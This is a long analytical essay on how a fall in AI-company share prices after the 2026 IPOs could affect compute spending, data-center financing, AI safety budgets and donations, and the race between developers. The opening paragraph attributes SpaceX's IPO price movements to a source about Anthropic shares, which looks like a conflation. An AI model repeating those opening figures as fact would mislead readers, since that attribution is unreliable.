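SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in June, including proceeds from the extra shares its banks sold. Its shares fell below the offer price about a month later, according to *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026). They later recovered and traded at $145.23 on October 28. By November 27 they had fallen 12%, to $127.44, according to *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (EconoTimes, 2026). They gained about 6% when trading resumed after Thanksgiving.

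The general market decline probably explains much of the autumn loss, but it cannot explain the earlier fall below the offer price, because the S&P 500 did not peak until October. In the nearly six months since its first close, SpaceX has trailed the market by 6 to 22 percentage points. That fits the pattern since 2000, in which the average IPO trailed older companies of similar size by about 9 points in its first six months, but a stock as volatile as SpaceX could easily do the same by chance.

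### What so short a record can show

If three-year market-adjusted IPO returns have a standard deviation of about 100 percentage points, which is plausible because many IPOs lose most of their value and the winners gain so much, then the average of n independent returns has a standard error of 100/√n points. For five listings that is about 45 points, more than twice the historical shortfall of about 20. Five listings could therefore easily average −20 if the true shortfall were zero, or +20 if it were 20. It would take 100 independent listings for a 20-point shortfall to reach two standard errors.

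AI companies are not independent, because they depend on the same investors, customers and chip suppliers. If the returns of any two have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of their average becomes

100 × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

With five listings and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 77 points, the same as for fewer than two independent companies. More AI listings would help very little, since at that correlation the standard error cannot fall below 71 points. Even a hundred AI companies that listed in 2026 and 2027 would mostly show how one technology did over one period. The correlation between direct rivals may be lower than 0.5, as the reaction to OpenAI's revenue suggests, but it would still be well above zero.

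A sample of five companies would also probably miss the rare successes that raise the historical average. Only 1.8% of past IPOs gained more than 500% in three years, so the chance that five typical companies include at least one is about 9%.

Anthropic's record is even shorter, at ten trading days. If a 20-point shortfall built up evenly over three years, only about 0.3 points would appear in that time. Anthropic's share price has typically moved 7% or 8% a day since its first close, which adds up to about 24 points over ten days by chance alone. Its 30% gain since the first close is only slightly larger.

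CoreWeave's shares closed their first day at the $40 offer price, reached $187 less than three months later and ended 2025 at about $72. Measured only through June 2025, it was one of the best IPOs in years.

These prices can still be evidence against a confident forecast. When Anthropic dropped below $83, the fund manager Peter Andersen told Reuters that "like most IPOs, it probably came in overpriced". Seven trading days later, its shares traded 52% above the offer price. Andersen may still be right about its value in three years, but the fall that prompted his remark was not evidence for it. Facebook fell below its offer price on its second trading day in 2012, and its shares are now worth many times what buyers paid.

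## How a fall in share prices would reach compute spending

A fall in a company's share price would affect its compute spending mainly if the company planned to fund that spending by selling shares, or if lenders pulled back at the same time, because the fall doesn't reduce the cash the company already has. AI companies differ greatly in how much they depend on selling shares or borrowing.

### When a low price stops investment

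Baker, Stein and Wurgler (2003), in *When Does the Market Matter?*, set out the conditions in a small model. A company wants to invest K dollars, and lenders will finance a fraction D of whatever it builds. It already has W dollars of cash and unused credit. It is equity-dependent if

W < K(1 − D)

Suppose a developer wants to build $100 billion of data centers, can borrow 40% of the cost and has $30 billion in cash. It needs $60 billion of its own, so it has to sell $30 billion of shares. If it already had $60 billion in cash, it could build them regardless of its share price.

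In this model, even an equity-dependent company cuts investment only if its managers think its share price is too low. Each extra dollar of investment requires 1 − D dollars of new shares. If existing owners lose u on every dollar of shares sold, a project must be worth at least 1 + u(1 − D) per dollar spent. When shares trade at half their true worth, buyers get two dollars of value for each dollar they pay, so u is 1. With D at 0.4, the developer then needs projects worth $1.60 per dollar, and it would drop one worth $1.30 that it would have built at a fair share price. Managers who agree with the lower price may also build less, because the projects look worse to them.

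In the model, overpricing doesn't affect investment the way underpricing does. A company with overpriced shares sells as many as it can, but it doesn't build more than it otherwise would. Baker and colleagues note that this changes if shareholders won't let the company hold on to the cash.

They tested the idea on 52,101 yearly observations of American companies from 1980 to 1999. They ranked companies by equity dependence, using an index that rises with debt and falls with cash flow, cash holdings and dividends. They estimated how capital spending varied with Q, the market value of a company's shares plus its debts, divided by the accounting value of its assets. When Q was 1 point lower, yearly capital spending was lower by 1.2% of assets in the least equity-dependent fifth of companies and by 3.3% in the most dependent fifth. Capital spending averaged 8.2% of assets a year, so the larger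 effect is substantial.

Q also reflects a company's prospects, which could affect investment without any mispricing. Baker and colleagues therefore looked at share returns over the following three years, since overpriced shares should do badly later. High investment was followed by low returns, and the link was stronger for equity-dependent companies, which a difference in prospects alone would not easily explain.

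The internet boom provides a cleaner test. In *Do stock prices influence corporate decisions?*, Campello and Graham (2013) studied manufacturers outside the technology industry, whose prospects had little to do with the excitement over the internet. Those that had trouble raising money invested much more when share prices were high. In *Do Stock Price Bubbles Influence Corporate Investment?*, Gilchrist, Himmelberg and Huberman built on Miller's argument that optimists set the price when short selling is difficult. They found that a company sold more shares and invested more when analysts disagreed more about its earnings.

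Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009) found in *Financing Innovation and Growth* that cash flow and share sales affected research spending at young high-technology companies but not at mature ones. The effect on young companies was large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the American research boom of the 1990s.

These studies are better evidence of which AI companies would cut compute spending first than of how much they would cut. Baker and colleagues capped Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets, at about 6 to limit the effect of extreme cases. Anthropic is valued at 48 times its sales, so its Q is probably far above that cap.

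### Raising $60 billion at a lower price

If a company worth $1.25 trillion, OpenAI's latest headline value, raises $60 billion by selling new shares, the buyers get 60/(1,250 + 60), or 4.6%, of the company. The next table repeats the calculation for lower values. The last column assumes that the company raises $60 billion in each of four years, with the same value before each sale.

| Value before the sale | Fraction sold | Fraction sold after four such sales |
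| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.25 trillion | 4.6% | 17% |
| $875 billion (30% lower) | 6.4% | 23% |
| $625 billion (50% lower) | 8.8% | 31% |
| $375 billion (70% lower) | 13.8% | 45% |

If the share price halves, existing owners give up about 4 more percentage points of the company in a single share sale. Few owners would abandon a project they believed in to avoid that. The dilution becomes serious only if the company has to keep selling shares at the low price.

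Finding buyers for new shares can be harder than accepting the dilution. OpenAI's $20 billion round is still only slightly more than half filled, although the full round would have diluted its owners by less than 2%. A lower price might have attracted more investors, but lowering the price doesn't always work. If a developer needs $120 billion to finish its data centers and investors expect it to raise only $60 billion, the first $60 billion may be wasted. Each investor therefore wants to know whether others will invest too, and a sharp fall in the share price can make them less likely to.

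### Three kinds of builder

The largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, have big profits from other businesses. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a July estimate by the data company FactSet that also includes finance leases and customers' prepayments and comes to nearly $800 billion.

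These companies now borrow heavily too. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank also counts Oracle and SpaceX as hyperscalers, according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026), so the four companies' own bonds would equal somewhat less than two-fifths of their planned capital spending.

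Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion over the coming years to leases, construction, energy and equipment, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. That equals roughly four years of their capital spending at the 2026 rate. Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion.

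Many of these commitments are not yet on the companies' balance sheets. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), the rating agency Moody's counted $969 billion of data-center lease commitments at the five largest American cloud companies at the end of 2025. Of that total, $662 billion was for leases that had not started, which accounting rules leave off the balance sheet. That $662 billion was more than the five companies' adjusted debt.

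Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so the cloud companies' spending partly depends on them. Anthropic's $895 billion of compute commitments is income its suppliers are counting on. If those payments were spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic's roughly $249 billion in cash would cover nearly three years of them, so Anthropic is not equity-dependent in the near term by Baker and colleagues' test. OpenAI probably is, since it is still looking for money and its revenue has stalled since September.

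A third group of companies, many of them known as neoclouds, builds data centers with borrowed money and rents them out. The best known is CoreWeave, which has about $50 billion of debt, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Stocks Fall as Investors Reassess AI Expansion Timeline* (2026). Parekh reports that SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, has not finished any data centers but has $430 billion of contracted future revenue, mostly from OpenAI. It needs $174 billion to build what it has promised.

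Some of this debt is secured on the chips. Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, warns that private lenders are financing the AI buildout against collateral that ages quickly. Private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks or bond markets) totaled $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion worldwide at the end of 2024, only part of it for AI.

Suppose a company borrows $8 billion to buy $10 billion of chips and repays $1.6 billion a year. If the chips lose a quarter of their value each year, they are worth $7.5 billion after one year, enough to cover the $6.4 billion the company still owes. If the resale price also halves in a crash, the chips are worth $3.75 billion, and selling them would repay less than 60% of the debt.

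In November 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another. The Bank put the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), this figure covers existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. It overlaps with the commitments above and is not a forecast of losses. The Bank was concerned that the companies may struggle to meet these obligations if investors lower their expectations of AI revenue.

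### What changed in autumn 2026

Lenders seem to have pulled back before shareholders did. Parekh reports that companies issued $113 billion of AI debt worldwide in June but only $23 billion in September, and the S&P 500 did not peak until October 6. Bond sales vary from month to month, so one weak September may exaggerate the change. In mid-October, though, the price of one CoreWeave bond fell until it yielded more than 15% a year, and investors were pricing in a more than 60% chance that the company would default. CoreWeave's chief executive called the moves irrational, and its shares later recovered some of their losses.

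Spending plans at the largest companies hardly changed. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion, to $170 billion, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, to $135 billion. Fitzgerald attributes Microsoft's cut to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. The four companies' combined forecast went from $720–745 billion in July to $720–740 billion. Alphabet and Microsoft also reported strong growth in their cloud businesses (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). But these forecasts came before the worst of the sell-off in November, so the next ones, early in 2027, will be a better test of its effect.

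*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives an estimate of $64 billion of planned data-center investment halted in the third quarter. Parekh cites a count of at least 47 large American projects that developers delayed or withdrew, or that authorities blocked, in 2026. Local opposition and a shortage of power caused many of these delays and cancellations, so not all of them were effects of finance. More than 1,000 American communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure that year, and some regulators refused grid connections to projects without their own power supply.

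A few cases do look like financing problems. SB Energy put its IPO on hold. By its chief executive's account, the neocloud Nebius has raised perhaps a fifth of the roughly $250 billion it needs for its planned capacity. Nscale, a British neocloud, has a $45 billion contract with Anthropic, which Anthropic can end if a large project in West Virginia is late. In August, Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running and planned to have nearly 500,000.

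### A moderate fall

In a moderate fall, where AI shares drop 30% and stay there for a year but lenders keep lending, the cloud companies would probably change their spending little. The lower share price would not reduce the cash they receive from customers. Alphabet might postpone some of the $70 billion it planned to raise from shares and convertible securities, but that sum is small beside its trillion dollars of commitments. The companies would also find it hard to cut spending quickly, because contracts already cover much of it for the next few years. They could more easily delay land purchases and any later phases of a site that had no signed construction contracts.

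A fall would affect developers more. Anthropic has cash, so it could wait to raise more. OpenAI would have to sell about 6.4% of the company instead of 4.6% to raise $60 billion, which is manageable if it can find buyers. It might accept a lower price, offer investors better protection, or sign fewer new compute contracts until its revenue grew again. Signing fewer contracts would hurt its suppliers even if OpenAI met all its existing commitments.

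The borrowers would pay higher interest rates. If CoreWeave eventually had to refinance all $50 billion of its debt at a rate 5 percentage points higher, its interest bill would rise by $2.5 billion a year. To see the effect on the price of compute, suppose a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and building, runs constantly for five years, and costs 30 cents an hour in electricity, repairs and staff. The owner has to charge about $1.50 an hour to break even at 10% interest, and about $1.66 at 15%. New data centers would therefore need to charge about 11% more, and the least promising projects would stop.

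A moderate fall in share prices would slow the growth of compute. Most of the cuts would be at neoclouds and at sites that have no customer yet. If demand for compute stayed strong, rents might rise, because fewer new data centers would open.

### A severe fall

In a severe fall, where AI shares drop 70% over two years and new share and bond sales nearly stop, research on the 2008 credit crisis is a better guide than research on share prices. In *The Real Effects of Financial Constraints*, Campello, Graham and Harvey (2010) surveyed chief financial officers. Of those whose companies had trouble getting credit, 86% had passed up attractive investments because of it. Duchin, Ozbas and Sensoy (2009) found that after August 2007 investment fell most at companies with little cash or a lot of short-term debt.

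By that standard, the neoclouds would get into trouble first. According to Parekh, CoreWeave commits to its buildings for at least 15 years, while its customers' contracts are shorter. If customers left when their contracts ended, or insisted on lower prices, CoreWeave would still owe the rent. Companies with half-built sites would be in more trouble, because an unfinished data center earns nothing and its owner could not borrow the money to finish it. Lenders would take over some sites and chips and sell or run them.

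Developers could spend only their revenue and their savings. Anthropic's cash would keep it going for years if it stopped signing new contracts. OpenAI would have to cut spending much sooner. It would start with whatever it had not yet contracted for, such as extra training capacity, and then ask its suppliers for easier terms. A supplier with few other customers would probably agree, because a bankrupt OpenAI would pay it even less. SB Energy would have little choice, because most of its expected revenue comes from OpenAI.

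If suppliers lacked the money to finish their data centers, customers would therefore escape some of their obligations to pay for them. Anthropic, for example, can leave the Nscale contract if the West Virginia site is late, and a builder that can't raise enough money will be late. This would help customers, but anyone who lent money against those contracts could lose most of it.

The cloud companies would have to cut spending too. If the $305 billion of bonds disappeared and they replaced none of it, their 2026 spending would fall from about $730 billion to about $425 billion, which is still about 70% more than the $250 billion that the four companies spent in 2024. They could limit the cut by buying back fewer of their own shares, but they would lose some of their income from developers, and their commitments to landlords and chip makers would remain. Shareholders who had lost 70% would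 also press managers to spend less, even at companies that could afford to continue.

The Bank of England thinks AI companies' demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates worldwide. If that demand collapsed, rates might fall, which would help companies that could still borrow. But the Bank also warned that investors with large losses on shares might have to sell government bonds, which would push rates up.

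Existing capacity would become cheap to rent if demand for it fell along with share prices. In the example above, the chip's owner has already spent the $40,000, so it gains from renting out the chip at any price above the 30 cents an hour it costs to run. Competition among owners with idle chips could push the rent from $1.50 an hour toward 30 cents, a fall of up to 80%. No one would build new capacity at such prices. If share prices fell but customers kept using AI as much as before, few chips would be idle and rents would stay close to $1.50.

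### The telecom bust and its limits as a guide

The closest precedent for a severe fall is the collapse of the telecom industry after 2000. Telecom companies had borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable for internet traffic that grew more slowly than they expected. Global Crossing, once worth more than $40 billion, went bankrupt in January 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of the reorganized business for $250 million. WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002 with more than $100 billion of assets on its books, a figure inflated by accounting fraud. American telecom companies cut their capital spending by roughly half between 2000 and 2003.

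Parekh puts American AI investment at 3.6% of GDP, already about three times the 1.1% that internet and telecom investment reached at its peak and more than the 2.2% that railroads reached. Halving AI investment would directly reduce spending in the economy by up to 1.8% of GDP, but American output would fall by less because the United States imports many of the chips.

In the telecom boom, builders relied largely on debt, and many had no other business to fall back on. Neoclouds resemble them, but the cloud companies will pay for much of the AI buildout out of their profits. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank of England expected outside investors, mostly lenders, to finance about half of AI infrastructure spending over five years. A crash in lending would therefore threaten a smaller share of spending than it did in the telecom boom, although the sums are far larger.

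Much of the fiber was also unused when the crash came, whereas AI companies are still short of compute, as Anthropic's short-notice rentals in the third quarter showed. The shortage could end quickly if AI revenue disappointed, as OpenAI's recently has, or if new chips and better software let developers do the same work with fewer machines.

The most important difference is how long the assets last. Fiber can stay in the ground for decades, and engineers can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. After the bust, new owners bought networks cheaply and used them for many years. AI hardware has a useful life of only four to six years, according to Shaping Tomorrow.

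A surplus of chips would therefore disappear much faster than a surplus of fiber. Suppose capacity exceeds demand by 30%, demand stays flat and nobody builds anything. If a fifth of the chips wear out or become obsolete each year, the surplus is gone in a little over a year, whereas a fiber surplus shrinking by 4% of capacity a year lasts more than six years. Cheap compute after an AI crash would be short-lived unless companies started buying chips again, although the buildings and power connections would remain useful for much longer.

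Because chips have short useful lives, a crash would be harder on lenders. A bank that took over a fiber network in 2002 could hold it until traffic grew, but a fund that took over a warehouse of three-year-old chips would have perhaps two years to earn its money back, and it would be renting them out while other lenders did the same.

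## What a fall in valuations would do to safety spending

AI safety work is research and testing meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. For example, researchers measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon or check whether it hides its mistakes. Developers, donors and governments pay for this work. It costs little compared with chips and data centers, but a fall in AI share prices could still reduce spending on it, because some of the largest donors hold most of their wealth in those shares and developers short of money would look for savings.

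### What developers disclose

American accounting rules require a listed company to report its total research spending, but not how much of it goes to safety. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' returns against the responsible development of AI, but that duty sets no minimum safety budget. Mowshowitz thought its IPO filing played down both the dangers of AI and how much the company would give up for safety, because Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal business.

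For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, asked AI developers how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind gave no numbers, though the first three named their teams. Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, reported more than ten. Developers have also become less open about compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that their average score on a disclosure index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with large gaps on computing resources.

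Outsiders' counts of safety staff differ widely. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the industry's safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the numbers behind this estimate, about 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Roughly 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. But *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which found 604 technical safety staff across companies, universities and nonprofits, put only 15 at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. Hiring alone is unlikely to explain a thirteenfold difference at OpenAI, so the two counts probably define safety work differently.

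Payroll would be small even at the larger count of 373 people. If each cost $2 million a year, including stock, the total would be about $750 million, less than a sixth of what Anthropic paid for extra compute at short notice in the third quarter. Safety teams' own compute could cost much more, but outsiders have no good figures. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of highly capable AI. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024 that the team never got it.

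Publication counts are a poor measure of safety spending. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used an AI model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, but Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate site that Finke did not search. Commenters also pointed out that developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so the totals leave out much of the work that safety competes with.

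### Donations that depend on AI shares

The largest single holder is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its holdings at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to more. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year. Since then it has approved $1 billion in grant commitments within eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a report by the Chinese technology news site TMTPost.

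The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to curing disease and "AI resilience". The latter includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research, so only part of the pledge will go to safety work. The Foundation could still afford the pledge if OpenAI's value fell. Judging by its headline valuations, OpenAI's share price has roughly doubled since October 2025. If the Foundation's year-end figure for its stake used the October price, its shares would still be worth about $84 billion after a 70% fall from today's level. Selling them would be harder, because OpenAI is private and its latest funding round is still unfilled.

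In October, Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. About half of its employees have pledged shares to charity, and the company matches those pledges three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their own shares. The table values these three sources of donations at the December 4 price of about $126, using share numbers implied by estimates in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026).

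| Source | Shares | Value at $126 | After a 30% fall | After a 70% fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $107 billion | $75 billion | $32 billion |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | about 800 million | $101 billion | $71 billion | $30 billion |
| Founders' pledges | about 1,350 million | $170 billion | $119 billion | $51 billion |

At the price private investors paid in May, the founders' pledge was worth nearly $80 billion, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. A fall of a little over half from its current value would only return it to that level.

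The Public Benefit Fund's value can rise faster than Anthropic's share price. The board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in value above a baseline, reportedly the $83 offer price. If the price rose from $83 to $124.50 and the board added the 2%, the fund would grow from $70 billion to about $148 billion. The shares closed just above $124.50 on December 4. A fall in the price would therefore reduce the value of the fund's existing shares and could also prevent it from receiving new ones.

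This fund may spend little on AI safety research, however. Anthropic explained in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it keeps safety research in-house because the work also has for-profit value. Its examples of what the fund might do are large donations to established nonprofits and payments to particular groups, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic wholly owns the fund and has not announced when it will pay out, so the company could delay payments if cash became scarce.

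Employees' donations are a better prospect for outside safety researchers, although the employees are also interested in global health and animal welfare. If 5% of their pledges and the match went to AI safety over ten years, that would be about $500 million a year at $126 a share and $150 million a year after a 70% fall. If the 604 researchers in the 2025 count cost $500,000 each, the whole field cost about $300 million that year, so even the smaller sum would add about half as much again.

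### What a pledge is worth after a fall

The table above treats every share as if its owner could sell it on the day of the fall. In practice, lock-ups delay sales. Donors may also have sold some shares earlier, and they usually give the money away over several years.

Suppose a donor has pledged 10 million shares worth $100 each, or $1 billion in total. In a moderate fall, the price drops to $70 immediately and, for simplicity, stays there. In a severe fall, it declines steadily to $30 over two years and stays there.

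| How the donor sells | Raised in a moderate fall | Raised in a severe fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything after six months | $700 million | $825 million |
| Everything after one year | $700 million | $650 million |
| A fifth after six months, then a fifth each year | $700 million | $440 million |
| A fifth before the fall, then a fifth after six months and each year after that | $760 million | $580 million |

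A donor who sells everything when a six-month lock-up ends does better in the severe fall than in the moderate one, because most of the severe fall comes later. Selling slowly is much worse. In the third row, the donor raises $165 million at the first sale, $95 million a year later and $60 million at each sale after that. An organization that had hired staff expecting $200 million a year would need to cut its budget by 70% within three years.

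Many donors at Anthropic can't sell their shares early. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders face a lock-up of up to a year, though they may be able to sell some shares after about six months. Employees who put their shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no yearly payout requirement, can then wait as long as they like before making grants.

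A fall could also make donors change their minds. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. If the founders withdrew them, it would probably not be because they needed the money. Their shares were worth roughly $140 billion at the offer price, so even after a 70% fall from that price, the unpledged fifth would be worth an average of more than $1 billion per founder. Employees with mortgages and fewer shares would have more reason to give less.

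Grantmakers have faced a fall in valuations before. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has for years been one of the largest outside funders of AI safety. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, whose parent company lost more than 60% of its market value in 2022. That year Open Philanthropy cut its tentative plan for gifts to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $500 million to $350 million. It had given them $300 million in 2021, so its giving to these charities still grew, but by less than planned because of the price fall.

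The FTX Future Fund did much worse. By September 2022 it had promised about $160 million in grants, some of them for AI safety, with money from the owners of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange collapsed that November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably not honor many of its grants. FTX failed because of fraud, so it is a poor guide to how often AI donors will default. But it does show the risk to small research groups that depend on one source of wealth and have not yet received the money.

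*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites a widely shared estimate from May that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving across all causes. If giving fell in proportion to share prices, that would become $26 billion after a 30% fall and $11 billion after a 70% fall. Such a fall would hurt safety organizations more if they had already signed leases and hired people based on the $37 billion estimate, but nonprofits do not seem to be counting on quick payments from Anthropic's staff.

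### Government money

Government safety budgets don't automatically fall when share prices do. Britain's 2025 Spending Review allotted £240 million over several years to the country's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British research funder, has a £59 million program on AI with strong safety guarantees. In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its own institute, and the United States Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American one.

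These sums are more dependable than pledged shares, but far smaller. One percent of Anthropic employees' pledges and the match would be worth about $300 million even after a 70% fall, roughly as much as the British institute's allocation. Public budgets would not make up for a large drop in donations unless governments increased them. A severe fall might make increases harder, because governments collect less tax on capital gains after a crash and politicians may think AI has become less urgent.

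### Would companies cut safety first?

Safety research earns no direct revenue and uses compute that a developer could sell to customers, so managers under pressure to cut losses might cut it first. Direct evidence from AI is limited to a few episodes. In one, Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in early 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts, after technology shares had fallen sharply. The team had already shrunk from about 30 people to seven. Microsoft was very profitable at the time and didn't need the savings, and it kept a separate office for responsible AI.

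OpenAI lost many safety researchers in 2024, when its valuation was rising. Fortune (2024) reported that, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on long-term safety remained. He blamed the departures on a shift toward products. High valuations do not protect safety work if managers would rather spend the money on something else.

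Studies of other industries provide more data, though only by analogy. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023), in *Research and/or Development?*, found that American companies hit harder by the 2008 financial crisis cut research much more than product development. Aghion, Askenazy, Berman and colleagues (2012), in *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment*, found that French companies with easy access to credit devoted a larger share of their investment to research in bad times, while companies that had trouble borrowing devoted a smaller share.

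Savings also help companies maintain research spending when valuations fall. Brown and Petersen (2011) estimated in *Cash Holdings and R&D Smoothing* that young American companies used their cash to reduce swings in research spending by about 75% during the boom and bust of 1998 to 2002. This suggests that safety research is more exposed to a fall in valuations at OpenAI than at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which have more money to fall back on.

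Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) suggests that listing itself could affect a company's research. He compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and withdrew. Because the two groups might differ in quality, he used falls in the Nasdaq in the weeks after filing, which make companies more likely to withdraw but have little to do with any one company's research. Companies that went public produced about as many patents as they would have if they had stayed private, but other inventors cited those patents about 40% less. Some of their best inventors left, and those who stayed did less influential work. The companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside.

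If going public affects safety research as it affected the influential patents in Bernstein's study, Anthropic's listing may threaten that research more than a later price fall would. But the companies he studied filed for their IPOs between 1985 and 2003 and were far smaller than Anthropic, and patent citations are a rough measure of research quality. He also found a smaller decline when the chief executive chaired the board and so had more protection from shareholders. Anthropic's voting structure likewise gives ordinary investors little power to demand cuts.

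A price fall might keep some researchers from leaving, because employees whose shares have lost 70% of their value are less able to retire or start a nonprofit. But their unvested shares are also worth less, so they have less reason to stay.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep safety staff. Business customers want models that resist misuse and don't leak their data. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths they blame on chatbots, and a company that had just dismissed its safety team would find it harder to defend itself in court. A reputation for safety may also help a company hire. Lazzaro (2024) suggested that distrust of OpenAI's leaders was helping rivals such as Anthropic recruit researchers.

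Those reasons apply mostly to work on current products, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and much less to research on controlling future models, which few customers or regulators ask for. The 2008 evidence is consistent with this. Developers short of money would probably protect product safety and cut long-term research. Even if they published a total safety budget, it might not show the change.

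Whether developers would cut safety teams' compute depends on why share prices fell. If customers kept buying and compute stayed scarce, every chip used for safety would still be unavailable to serve paying customers. If demand collapsed, developers would have idle chips that they had already agreed to pay for, and could give researchers more of them at almost no extra cost. If rental prices also fell, from $1.50 to 30 cents per chip-hour, the annual bill for a team renting 10,000 chips would drop from about $131 million to $26 million.

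Outside researchers would gain from lower prices too. Suppose a nonprofit spends $10 million a year, half on compute and half on salaries, and its donor's shares fall 70%, cutting its budget to $3 million. If compute now costs half as much and salaries have fallen by a fifth, the old program would cost $6.5 million, so $3 million would cover 46% of it instead of 30%. Donors who had sold shares before the fall, and governments with fixed budgets, could hire researchers who had been too expensive a year earlier.

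## Whether a fall would slow or sharpen the race between developers

A developer with a full safety budget may still rush out a model if it thinks a rival is about to overtake it. A fall in share prices could ease that pressure because fewer companies could afford to race, but it could also make the remaining ones more desperate.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) uses a simple model to describe the trade-off between speed and safety. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill, c, is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

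In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows any team's skill, even their own, a team that takes slightly fewer precautions gains se/μ per unit of reduction from its better chance of winning and loses 1/n from the added risk of disaster. These balance at s = μ/(en), or at full precautions if that is above 1. If everybody knows everybody's skill, the best team wins and sets s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the next team, so a team that is further ahead can take more precautions.

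A price fall could change both n and e. Suppose a safe outcome is worth 60 to a developer's owners whoever wins, and winning is worth another 60. Then e is 60/120, or 0.5. If the fall halves the extra value of winning to 30, e drops to 30/90, or 0.33. But if losing would then also bankrupt the developer and cost its owners 50, e rises to 80/90, or 0.89. The next table gives the risk of disaster when μ = 2, so that the range of skill matters twice as much as precautions do.

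| Situation | Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the fall | 5 | 0.50 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams run out of money | 3 | 0.50 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 0.33 | 0% | 14% | 22% |
| Losers also go bankrupt | 3 | 0.89 | 25% | 46% | 49% |

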